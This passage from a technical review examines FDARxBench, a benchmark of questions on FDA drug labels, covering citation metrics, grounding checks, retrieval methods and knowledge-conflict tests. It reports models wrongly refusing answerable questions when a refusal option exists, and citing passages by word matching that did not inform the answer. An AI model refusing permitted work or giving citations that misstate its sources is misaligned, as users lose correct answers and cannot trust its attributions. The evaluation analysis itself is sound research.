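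A citation F1 of 0.53 therefore does not mean that about half the citations are wrong. Xiong and colleagues suggest that future versions could store groups of interchangeable passages and accept any of them, though this would take more preparation. An easier first step would be to have people read a sample of the citations that scored 0 and count how many support the answer.

### Right law, wrong article

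A citation can also be partly right. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,138 questions about financial rules from two EU regulators, which publish official answers. It defines citation F1 at two levels. The looser level requires only that a citation name the right law, while the stricter one also requires the right article.

In one example, the official answer cites Article 28(3) of Regulation 2022/2554. An answer that cites Article 126(3) of the same regulation counts as correct under the looser measure but not the stricter one. An answer that cites Article 28(3) of a different law, the directive on investment fund managers, is wrong under both.

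The same distinction would be useful for drug labels. An assessor given a citation to the wrong dosage subsection is already close to the answer, but one sent to the side effects section has to start again. FDARxBench stores the section title and code of every passage, so its developers could calculate a looser score without new annotation.

FinRegQA-EU also shows why an LLM judge is a poor substitute for checking citations. Rakhmasari and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, in several ways. Three LLM judges gave the highest overall marks to the version trained to imitate good answers (2.28 out of 5, up from 1.96 before training). That version averaged 5.1 citations per answer, while the versions trained on pairs of better and worse answers averaged fewer than two. But its citation F1 fell from 0.245 before training to 0.18, the lowest of any version.

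One question was whether an EU rule on verifying a payer's identity applies to purchases by invoice when a credit line covers the payment. It does. The model trained by imitation wrote 415 words with seven citations and stated the opposite of the rule. Another version answered correctly in 24 words with one citation. The judges gave the long answer the higher mark for citation quality.

The judges also disagreed with each other about citations. Agreement between two of them, Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash, was 0.68 for accuracy but only 0.01 for citation quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

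The official answers cite only some of the relevant provisions, so a valid citation that the regulator left out counts as an error. A low F1 therefore does not prove that the extra citations were invented. The scores are also not comparable with FDARxBench's, because the models received the name of the law and some background but not its text, and so had to cite from memory.

### Match, support and reliance

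The scores so far do not separate three questions about an answer:

- **Match:** does it agree with the reference answer? GPT-5.1's grades measure this.
- **Support:** does the cited text back it up? Citation F1 gives only a rough idea, because it checks whether a passage is on a list and ignores what the passage contains.
- **Reliance:** did the model use that text to produce the answer? No score in FDARxBench measures this directly.

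A model that answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite can do well on match and support but fail on reliance.

### Checking support claim by claim

The most direct way to test whether a document supports an answer is to split the answer into single claims and compare each with the document. *Trustworthiness in Medical Product Question Answering by Large Language Models* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024) did this with drug labels. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 2,000 patient-style questions about 100 prescription drugs, then split its answers into 55,388 claims, or about 28 per answer. A smaller model sorted the claims into uses, warnings, side effects and other. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared each claim in the first three groups with the full label. An answer counted as defective if the label contradicted any of these claims.

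To test the checker, Lopez-Martinez paired each of 453 claims with the right label and with the label of a randomly chosen drug, and had a person classify all 906 pairs. Claude recognized only 81% of the unsupported claims, even though many of the pairs involved an unrelated drug and should have been easy.

False alarms also matter when one claim judged unsupported fails the whole answer. The published rates imply that Claude 3 Sonnet wrongly called up to 4% of supported claims unsupported. At 4%, if errors are independent, an answer with 28 supported claims would pass only about a third of the time, while an answer with three would pass almost 90% of the time. Claim-by-claim checks therefore suit the short answers in FDARxBench better than long ones. Claude 3 Sonnet is an old model, and current models should make fewer of both kinds of error.

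FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, applies a similar rule. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version, in which people wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each grade the whole response, and the benchmark averages their results to reduce the effect of either model favoring its own answers.

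The judges also disqualify responses that avoid the request. For example, one request was to summarize the main reasons a company's revenue fell. The response that the company "faced challenges" is true to the document but useless. Without this rule, a model could raise its score by writing as little as possible.

FACTS Grounding compares a response with the whole document and does not score citations, so how often the document repeats a fact doesn't affect the grade. The judges are again the weak point. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses that people had rated. The published rates imply that 68 of these were ungrounded, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and GPT-5 caught 46. Across all the responses, Gemini agreed with people on 76% and GPT-5 on 72%, both below the 79% that would have resulted from calling every response grounded.

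In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2%, followed by the two models that also served as judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9% and GPT-5 at 69.6%. Their rankings may be accurate, but using two judges does not rule out self-preference when both are also being graded.

Neither check tests whether the passage a model cites supports its claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) does this for AI agents that write research reports from the web. Its software pairs each claim with its citation, fetches the cited source and scores the pair in three ways. According to Rakhmasari and colleagues, the paper found that 39% to 77% of cited claims were correct, depending on the model. The method would be simpler to apply to drug labels, because every source is a numbered passage in the same document. It would also give credit for any passage that contains the right dose, even if it is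 not a gold passage.

### Testing whether the model used the passage

A citation can support a claim without showing where the model got it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) treats a citation as faithful only if the cited document influenced the statement. Testing this requires changing the text the model reads and checking whether its answer changes.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) improved a test of this kind that Wallat and colleagues introduced in 2025. A model first answers a question from five passages, citing one passage for each sentence of its answer. The researchers then copy four words from the answer into a passage the model did not cite, and ask the question again. The passage that supports the answer is still there, so a model that cites by meaning should not change its citation.

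In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

This happened with 14% and 15% of the cited sentences in two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% in a third, and 3% in a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control without the added words, to count how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. When they added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, it cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the added words the figure was 100%, so the words did not make the model more likely to cite these passages.

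Three search agents built on the same model and rewarded for correct final answers still moved their citations about as often as the original did. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. All four models have only 7 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the much larger models now in use.

A citation that moves shows that the model chose it by matching words, but the answer itself may still have come from the right passage. Another test would be to change the dose throughout the supplied copy, for instance from 8.9 mg to 7.9 mg, and see whether the model still answers 8.9 mg. This works like asking about a revised label but doesn't require a real revision.

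## Testing with no document, the whole label or only the right passages

FDARxBench varies how much of a drug label a model sees, but doesn't alter the doses in it. Each of the ten models answers the same questions with no document, with the whole label, and with only the passages from which the question was written. Comparing the three scores should help show whether a model fails because it doesn't know the answer, doesn't find it, or doesn't understand it.

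### What each condition is for

In the closed-book condition, the model sees only the question, so a right answer comes either from training or from a guess. Xiong and colleagues use this condition as a lower bound and to check how much of the labels the models have already learned.

The gold-passage condition tests reading and reasoning without search. The model receives the right passages, so its score should be an upper bound. The full-label condition tests the whole task that an assessor would hand over. The model must find the evidence, answer the question and cite the source, or refuse if the label has no answer.

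All three prompts begin in the same way. They tell the model that it is helping FDA reviewers with questions about a single drug label, and that it should answer in one to three sentences and not invent facts that the label does not support. The rest differs:

| | Closed-book | Full-label | Gold-passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text supplied | None | The whole label, in numbered passages | The gold passages |
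| What the model may use | Its existing knowledge | Only the label | Only the passages |
| Citations | Not requested | Required | Not requested |
| Refusal option | None | Yes | None |
| Output format | Free | Two fixed lines | Free |

In the full-label condition, the model must list the passages that best support its answer. If the answer "truly cannot be determined from the label", it must instead reply NOT_ANSWERABLE and leave the list empty. This condition therefore differs from the other two in its instructions as well as its text, which complicates almost every comparison between them.

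### The scores

The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5.1 graded correct.

| Model | Closed-book, factual | Closed-book, multi-hop | Full-label, factual | Full-label, multi-hop | Gold-passage, factual | Gold-passage, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.369 | 0.393 | 0.562 | 0.427 | 0.794 | 0.728 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.784 | 0.653 |
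| GPT-5.2 | 0.292 | 0.452 | 0.541 | 0.417 | 0.817 | 0.806 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.343 | 0.515 | 0.546 | 0.461 | 0.810 | 0.805 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.242 | 0.442 | 0.507 | 0.456 | 0.806 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.186 | 0.370 | 0.530 | 0.473 | 0.786 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.500 | 0.256 | 0.777 | 0.668 |
| Average of all ten | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

On factual questions, providing the whole label more than doubles the average score, and providing only the gold passages raises it further, by about the same amount. On multi-hop questions, the whole label adds only 0.06 to the average, while the gold passages add 0.40.

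Most models probably read the short gold passages well, and many of the remaining errors probably come from narrow reference answers and strict grading. The factual scores run only from 0.776 to 0.817 across all ten models, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, comes within 0.04 of GPT-5.2. If difficult reading caused the errors, the stronger models should be much further ahead. Xiong and colleagues instead take the gold-passage scores as a sign that the questions are hard even for a model that has the right text.

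The multi-hop scores vary more, but the differences don't match the models' general ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores lower than Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 32B scores higher than both Claude models. Scores in the gold-passage condition are therefore a reasonable estimate of the highest score possible under FDARxBench's grading, but a poor way to rank models by how well they read.

Claude Opus 4.6 answers 37% of factual questions correctly with no document, and many of those questions ask for an exact dose or measurement that would be hard to guess. Xiong and colleagues conclude from the low average closed-book scores that current models do not have access to the labels in the benchmark, but this is too strong for the best models. Even when Claude Opus 4.6 is given the whole label and scores 0.562, some of its correct answers may come from memory.

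All ten models also do better on multi-hop questions than on factual ones when they have no document. This is surprising, since a multi-hop answer should need two facts instead of one. The wording of the questions probably explains it. One of the examples that the developers gave GPT-4o-mini to imitate asks why women must not take an osteoporosis drug during pregnancy. It is easy to guess that the drug might harm the baby. Another question, from the sample that FDA experts rated, asks why doctors should not prescribe the antibiotic Nuzyra to patients without a confirmed bacterial infection. A model that knows about antibiotic resistance can answer this well without seeing the Nuzyra label. But a question in the same sample about the volume of distribution of ethionamide, a tuberculosis drug, requires one particular number.

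### Why Llama 3.1 8B scores almost zero from memory

Without a document, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers about 20 of the 9,888 factual questions and about 10 of the 3,400 multi-hop questions. Lack of knowledge alone is unlikely to explain scores this low. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked the model's predecessor, Llama 3 8B, 249 questions about drug doses without a document, and it answered 32% correctly. Those questions came from a medical reference site and each had a single number as its answer, so they were probably easier, but not by enough to explain a score of about 0.2% on the factual questions.

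Llama 3.1 8B more likely declined to answer. The closed-book prompt tells the model that it cannot see the label, and that it should use its existing knowledge but must not invent facts the label does not support. A model that takes the rule against inventing facts literally has to decline, because it can't check anything against a label it can't see.

The wording of Llama 3.1 8B's answers also suggests that it often declined to answer. A full sentence with the wrong dose still shares many words with the reference answer, while a refusal shares few. On METEOR, a word-overlap score that also credits synonyms, the model's closed-book factual answers score 0.11, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for the other seven models with published overlap scores. Ministral 3 14B scores lowest of these seven and has the second-lowest closed-book accuracy, 0.087, so it may have declined often too.

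Xiong and colleagues do not explain the near-zero score, but they could do so without running any model again. GPT-5.1's grades already separate wrong answers from questions not attempted, so publishing both counts for each condition would be enough.

Until then, a closed-book score mixes what a model knows with how willing it is to guess:

closed-book accuracy = share of questions attempted × accuracy on those questions

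A model that attempts every question and gets 30% right scores 0.30, while one that attempts half of them and gets 50% of those right scores 0.25, although its answers are more reliable. Leaving out Llama 3.1 8B raises the closed-book averages from 0.22 to 0.25 for factual questions and from 0.34 to 0.37 for multi-hop questions.

### Two models that do better without the label

GPT-5.1 answers 51.5% of multi-hop questions correctly with no document but only 46.1% with the whole label. GPT-5.2 falls from 45.2% to 41.7%. The other eight models do better with the label, although GPT-4o-mini gains only 1.4 points. With 3,400 questions, chance is unlikely to explain either drop.

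The drop means that at least about 180 of GPT-5.1's answers went from right to wrong when it received the document containing the answer. The true number is probably higher, since other answers must have gone from wrong to right. Only a question-by-question comparison would show how many changed each way.

The refusal option is the most likely cause of the reversal. With the whole label, GPT-5.1 wrongly refused 31% of multi-hop questions and GPT-5.2 refused 37%. Neither model had the option to refuse in the closed-book condition, where a plausible guess could earn credit. GPT-5.1 would have matched its closed-book score if it had answered the questions it wrongly refused and got 18% of them right. GPT-5.2 would have needed to get 10% right.

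With the label, both models were right on about two-thirds of the questions they answered, well above their closed-book scores. That comparison somewhat overstates the label's benefit, because the questions they refused were probably harder than average. But it still suggests that the label improved the answers they gave.

Frequent refusals produce a reversal only when the model also does unusually well from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 34% of multi-hop questions with the label and still gained 10 points from having it, because its closed-book score was only 0.272. The length of the labels may also contribute, by making the evidence harder to find, and so may the demand for citations, which gives the model a second task. FDARxBench doesn't isolate either effect, because it always changes both together with the refusal option.

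### The same comparison on environmental impact statements

A benchmark from another field tests whether a whole document can lower scores even without a refusal option. Meyur, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting*, introduced NEPAQuAD, a set of 1,590 questions on nine US environmental impact statements. Federal agencies must write these documents before major projects that could significantly affect the environment. The longest of the nine has nearly 900 pages and more than 600,000 tokens, about 80 times as many as the average label in FDARxBench.

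Experts at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and elsewhere chose ten passages from each document, and GPT-4 wrote questions and answers from them. GPT-4 and four other models then answered with no document, the whole document, three passages found by a search program, or the gold passage. The scores are percentages:

| Model | No document | Whole document | Three retrieved passages | Gold passage |
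|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.0 | 63.7 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 66.5 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.8 | 65.9 | 75.5 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.0 | 61.8 | 72.9 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.4 | 59.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 |

Three of the five models did worse with the whole document than with no document. The sample prompt in Meyur and colleagues' paper contains no option to refuse and no request for citations, so such instructions probably did not cause the drop.

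However, cutting the documents to fit is a simpler explanation than confusion over a long text. GPT-4 and Claude could take only 128,000 tokens, so the team shortened the documents for them. The Llama and Mistral models could not hold the longest documents either. If the cut removed the gold passage, the model received a lot of irrelevant text and no answer. Of the five models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for every document. Its score rose 3 points when it received the whole document and another 15 when it received only the gold passage, so even a model that can hold the complete text may make poor use of it.

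The questions may also lower scores in the whole-document condition. For example, the stored answer to "Does the definition of resource include biological studies?" is no. That is right for the gold passage, which defines socioeconomic resources such as jobs and housing. But an environmental impact statement may well define biological resources in another section, so a model that reads the whole document could reasonably answer yes. Like the Wakix question, this one is clear only to someone who has seen the passage it is based on.

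NEPAQuAD's no-document scores are much higher than FDARxBench's, but that does not mean the models knew more about environmental reviews than about drug labels. Half of NEPAQuAD's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing gets about half of those right. On the others, an answer on the right subject with the wrong details can earn partial credit, because 75% of the score comes from GPT-4's comparison of the facts with the reference answer and 25% from similarity in meaning.

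GPT-4 also wrote the questions, graded the open answers and took the test, although it came first only in the no-document condition. Experts who checked 100 of the questions approved 93 of the answers by majority vote, so errors in the reference answers are a smaller problem. The main reason for caution now is that all five models date from 2023 or 2024, and the size limit that probably spoiled the whole-document comparison constrains current models much less.

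### Changing one thing at a time

FDARxBench's makers could find out why the whole label scores so far below the gold passages with two more runs for each model:

1. Give the model the gold passages with the existing prompt.
2. Add the refusal option.
3. Add the demand for citations and the fixed output format.
4. Replace the gold passages with the whole label.

The first and last runs already exist. The difference between the first and second runs is the effect of the refusal option, between the second and third the effect of the citations and format, and between the third and last the effect of the extra text.

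The order could affect the results, though. A model that sees one relevant passage may rarely refuse, so the refusal option would look harmless in the second run, even if it causes many false refusals with a whole label. Testing every combination avoids this problem. That takes eight runs, since there are two amounts of text, each tested with and without a refusal option and with and without citations.

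These runs don't need all the questions. If a fifth of the answers change between right and wrong from one run to another, about 600 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Eight runs on 600 questions come to 4,800 answers per model, less than a third of the number needed to run the full benchmark once. The grader should receive only the answers, with the citations removed, so that it can't tell which run they came from.

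The closed-book condition also needs two versions. One should require a best guess, to measure how much the model can recall. The other should allow "I don't know" as an answer, to test whether the model can distinguish reliable recall from unreliable recall.

Another way to reduce the role of memory is to choose questions that a model can't answer without the document. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), a Google paper, did this for RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. Half came from US drug labels and half from the British National Formulary, a reference book for prescribers. Gemini 1.5 Flash drafted the questions, and the team selected from those Gemini could answer only with the label. Pharmacists then corrected the questions and rated their difficulty.

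Google tested AMIE, its medical conversation system, and a small group of primary care doctors, both with and without reference material:

| | Easier questions, without | Easier questions, with | Harder questions, without | Harder questions, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 53% | 74% | 51% | 58% |
| Doctors | 47% | 67% | 42% | 48% |

Reference material helped AMIE and the doctors by almost the same amount, about 21 points on easier questions and 6 or 7 on harder ones. Their tasks differed slightly because the doctors were given the right label and AMIE had to search for it. Still, the small gain on harder questions suggests that finding the text was not the main difficulty there, at least for the doctors.

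The selection did not fully remove the effect of memory. AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model used to choose the questions, but still got about half of them right without any references. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would get about 25% right, and the pharmacists' later changes may have made some questions easier. The paper acknowledges that the selection also made the set harder than ordinary questions about medicines. Because newer models can answer more questions from memory than Gemini 1.5 Flash could, someone would have to repeat the selection regularly.

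### When memory and document disagree

None of these conditions shows what a model does when its memory contradicts the label, which can happen whenever FDA changes a label after the model's training ends. In November 2026, *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s* (Coffey, 2026) reported that FDA was requiring a warning about a rare eye condition on the labels of 12 GLP-1 drugs, including the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Zepbound. A model trained earlier may remember labels without that warning.

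Such a revision allows a test with two genuine documents. If an assessor asks what the label warns about this eye condition, the model should refuse when given the old version and state the warning when given the new one. Only a model that does both is clearly using the document. One that refuses both times may be relying on an old memory of the label, and one that gives the warning both times may be repeating something it learned from medical news.

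For ClashEval, Wu and colleagues asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They first asked without a document, to record each model's answer from training alone. They then supplied a text containing either the correct answer or an altered one. To alter a dose, they multiplied the true number by one of ten factors between 0.1 and 10.

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The reference page gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. When it read the page, it answered 30 mg. When the page gave 45 mg instead, it answered 45 mg, but when the page gave 3 mg, 12 mg or 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. It followed the document only when the number was fairly close to the real dose.

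The table gives results for four of the six models. The first two columns cover all subjects, and the last two cover only drug doses.

| Model | Followed an altered text when its memory was right | Followed a correct text when its memory was wrong | Doses right with no text | Doses right with the correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 31% | 90% | 57% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% | 58% | 86% |
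| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% | 21% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 79% | 32% | 60% |

Wu and colleagues count it as an error when a model follows an altered text, because they were studying systems that collect web pages, which may be wrong. An assessor working from an official label usually wants the model to follow the text, because the label is the authority. A model that replaces the label's dose with a remembered one has failed, even if the remembered dose was once correct. By that standard, GPT-4o did better than Claude 3 Opus, which had the best overall score in ClashEval.

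However, if a label gives ten times the usual dose, the cause may be a typing or file conversion error. The most useful answer would then report the number in the label and warn that it looks unusual. FDARxBench has no grade for such an answer, which might even lose credit because of the warning.

The models followed the text less often when they assigned a higher probability to the answer they gave without it. For every ten-point rise in that probability, the rate at which they followed the text fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. They also followed the text less often when its number was further from the one in their own answer. The riskiest case is therefore a large change to the dose of a well-known drug, and a test that uses only small changes would miss it.

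Prompt wording also affects how closely a model follows the text. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a strict prompt to answer only from the text, a standard prompt to use the text, and a loose prompt that allowed it to use its own judgment. GPT-4 followed the text least under the loose prompt. FDARxBench's full-label prompt is closest to the strict one, so models may follow a drug label more often than the ClashEval rates suggest.

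Even with the correct text, models did worse on doses than on most other subjects. GPT-4o answered 99% of questions about names correctly, but only 86% of those about doses. Drug pages often give several doses for different patients and uses, so the model may have picked the wrong one, or the question may not have specified which dose was meant. A test with altered doses must allow for this, because a model that fails to give the altered number may have misread the page rather than relied on memory. Testers can tell which happened by checking whether the wrong answer matches the one the model gave with no document.

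All six models are from 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful and would work well with FDARxBench's 700 labels.

### Scores for newer models

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published FDARxBench results for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Stronger models would probably gain most in the full-label condition, where there is a lot of room to improve, and little on factual questions in the gold-passage condition, where even the small models are already close to the best score.

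*Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) presented a newer Google DeepMind system and tested it on the US part of RxQA. The Decoder reports that the system scored 73.3% and GPT-5.4 with web search scored 72.7%. Doctors scored 61.3% with reference books and 48.3% without. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4.

The DeepMind system's lead over GPT-5.4 grew when the team asked the questions in open form, without answer options. Karthikesalingam and colleagues consider this the more realistic test, since doctors don't choose from four options when they look something up. It is also closer to FDARxBench, whose questions are all open. Two systems that nearly tie on multiple-choice questions can therefore still differ in how well they answer an assessor's questions.

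According to FDA's announcement of Altman's talk in March 2026, FDARxBench's developers also fine-tuned a publicly available model on part of the benchmark and tested it on the rest. The announcement gives no scores, and interpreting them will require knowing how the team divided the questions. If questions about the same label appear in both parts, the model could memorize facts from that label in training and use them to answer the test questions. It could also learn to write short answers in GPT-4o-mini's style, which would raise its grades without making it better at reading labels. Keeping all the questions about a given label in one part would prevent most of the memorization problem, but the model could still learn the style.

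## Finding the right passage

A search program can pick out passages from a label so that the model reads only those before it answers. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. On the environmental impact statements, all five models did better with three retrieved passages than with the whole document.

FDARxBench tests the search step alone. A program ranks passages for each factual and multi-hop question. The score is recall at k, the share of gold passages that appear in the top k. If a question has two gold passages and the program ranks them second and eighth, recall is 0 at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 5 and 1 at k = 10.

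### Matching words

BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a passage by adding up a value for each word of the question:

value = idf × f × (k1 + 1) / (f + k1 × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is how often the word occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. Inverse document frequency (idf) gives rare words more weight. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages and n is how many contain the word. k1 limits how much repetition adds to the score, and b controls the penalty for long passages. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) uses the usual defaults, k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, but notes that the best values differ between collections.

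Suppose a label has 46 passages, of which 4 contain "starting" and 20 contain "dose". The idf is 2.35 for "starting" and 0.83 for "dose". For the search "starting dose", two passages of average length would score as follows:

- "Starting" once and "dose" twice: 2.35 × 1 + 0.83 × 1.375 = 3.49
- "Dose" six times: 0.83 × 1.83 = 1.52

The rare word outweighs the repeated common one. If the higher-scoring passage were twice the average length, its score would drop to 2.56.

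BM25 misses synonyms. The evidence stored for the Wakix question uses "initiate" and "dosage" instead of the question's "starting" and "dose". BM25 can still match "recommended", "adult" and "patients", but those words are common in labels. The drug's name hardly helps within one label because most passages contain it. It helps far more in a search across many labels, where the program must also find the right product and version.

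### Matching meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The search program compares the question's list q with each passage's list p, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The numerator multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and the denominator corrects for the size of the numbers. With two-number lists, a question represented by (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, to a passage represented by (4, 3), and 0 to one represented by (4, −3). Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Because the comparison uses these numbers, "initiate" can match "starting dose" without a shared word.

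Because one list has to represent a whole passage, small but important details can be lost. Two Wakix subsections that differ only in the patient group and the maximum dose will have very similar lists. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in rulebooks, where provisions in different chapters often share nearly all their wording but differ in scope or exemptions, which misleads keyword search too.

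A reranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores how relevant the passage is, can help. *RegGuard* (2026), which describes an assistant for pharmaceutical regulation, uses one because it can pick up differences in scope, conditions and exceptions that a search misses when it embeds the question and passage separately. Rerankers are slower, so they usually reorder only the top results of a faster search.

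### Combining two rankings

Keyword and embedding searches make different mistakes, so developers often combine them. BM25 scores and similarities are on different scales. Xiong and colleagues therefore convert both to z-scores, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and then take a weighted sum:

hybrid score = w × embedding z-score + (1 − w) × BM25 z-score

Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) ignores the scores and uses only the positions:

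RRF score = 1 / (60 + BM25 rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

Under RRF, a passage ranked 1st by BM25 and 20th by embeddings scores 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.029. A passage ranked 3rd by both scores 2/63 = 0.032 and is placed higher, even if BM25 scored the first passage far above it. RRF favours passages that both methods rank well but ignores the gaps between their scores, which can lower recall. Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, searched US company filings and found a recall at 5 of 0.695 with RRF and 0.726 when the two methods' scores were combined with equal weights.

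### Results on drug labels

The table shows recall on FDARxBench. MiniLM is a small embedding model from 2020, and ReContriever is another from 2023. The hybrid combines BM25 and MiniLM with equal weights, which worked best of the four weightings tested.

| Method | Factual, at 1 | Multi-hop, at 1 | Factual, at 5 | Multi-hop, at 5 | Factual, at 10 | Multi-hop, at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
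| BM25 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| MiniLM | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| ReContriever | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hybrid | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RRF | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Multi-hop questions have two gold passages, so their recall at 1 cannot exceed 0.5, and the hybrid's score of 0.37 means that its top passage was gold for 74% of them. Recall is also limited for a few factual questions, whose evidence is a whole section. This probably also explains why recall at 10 is lower for factual questions than for multi-hop ones.

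With a multi-hop recall of 0.90, the share of questions with all their evidence could be as low as 80%, because the program may have found only one of the two passages for some questions. When only the top five passages are counted, the share with both is between 60% and 80%.

Xiong and colleagues don't specify whether each search covers one label or all 700. If it covers one, ten passages are more than a fifth of the average label's 46, and recall at 10 is automatically 1 for any label with ten or fewer. In that case, recall at 1 or 5 is more informative.

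The hybrid's rankings compare well with the citations of the ten models that read the whole label. When the hybrid returns exactly as many passages as there are gold passages, its recall equals its F1, which is 0.61 on factual questions and 0.58 on multi-hop ones. The models' best citation F1 scores were 0.53 and 0.46, respectively. The comparison favors the hybrid because it never refuses and uses the number of gold passages, which a real system would not have.

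### Do drug labels favor keyword search?

Xiong and colleagues conclude from BM25's lead that finding evidence in labels depends more on shared words than on similar meaning. But the test itself could have produced this lead. Questions written from a passage tend to reuse its words, which also favored BM25 on FormBench. The embedding models are also weak by current standards, and one of them, MiniLM, by default ignores everything after a passage's first 256 tokens.

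Whether embedding search beats keyword search can depend on the embedding model. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Singh, 2026) compared five embedding models with BM25, a keyword search method, on 800 machine-written questions about four Indian government documents. MiniLM tied with BM25. E5-base, BGE-base and BGE-small beat BM25 in 72% to 86% of comparisons, while MPNet-base lost to it in 72%. The type of document also mattered. BM25 did better on the rules about leave and conduct, while embeddings did better on a large compilation of rules and on the Right to Information Act.

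Those models all date from 2023 or earlier. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) uses a 2025 model on Korean research-funding rules and on HIPAA, the US health privacy rules. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses models from 2025 and 2026 on Canadian court decisions. The table compares the results of these two papers with those for the company filings and for the Abu Dhabi financial rulebooks that Deußer and colleagues searched.

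| Documents | Recall at | BM25 | Embeddings | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi financial rules | 10 | 0.68 | 0.76 | E5-large-v2 |
| Korean research-funding rules | 10 | 0.35 | 0.56 | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
| HIPAA | 10 | 0.94 | 0.90 | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
| US company filings | 5 | 0.64 | 0.59 | text-embedding-3-large |
| Canadian court decisions | 10 | 0.19 | 0.46 | Gemini Embedding 2 |

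The wording of the questions probably explains much of the variation. The questions about filings name the company and the year, which BM25 can match exactly. Many of the Canadian questions imitate ordinary people describing their problems in words judges don't use, such as an ex who "won't leave my house". The Canadian gap also has other causes. BM25 searched whole decisions while the embeddings covered shorter pieces, and the Gemini system drafted answers and used them to search again. In Korean, particles attach to nouns, so a simple keyword search misses many matches. The HIPAA set has only 100 questions, too few for a four-point difference to mean much.

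FDA assessors use the vocabulary of labels, such as Cmax and AUC, so keyword search should work better for them than for the public. But BM25's lead on FDARxBench is good evidence only that it beats two old models on machine-written questions. A current embedding model would probably match or beat it, especially on reworded questions. Running both on the original and reworded questions would test this, and it would take little compute because the 700 labels have only about 32,000 passages.

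FDARxBench has no results for rerankers either. On company filings, Akarsu and colleagues raised recall at 5 from 0.695 to 0.816 by reranking the hybrid's top 50 documents. Reranking gained only two points on the Korean rules, and in Zhao and colleagues' tests it helped some embedding models but not others. Drug labels are an easy case for reranking because the average label has 46 passages. A reranker could score all of them, without an earlier search that might miss the answer.

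### When one rule depends on another

All these methods rank a passage by how well it matches the question. They can fail when the answer also depends on a rule that the matching passage cites.

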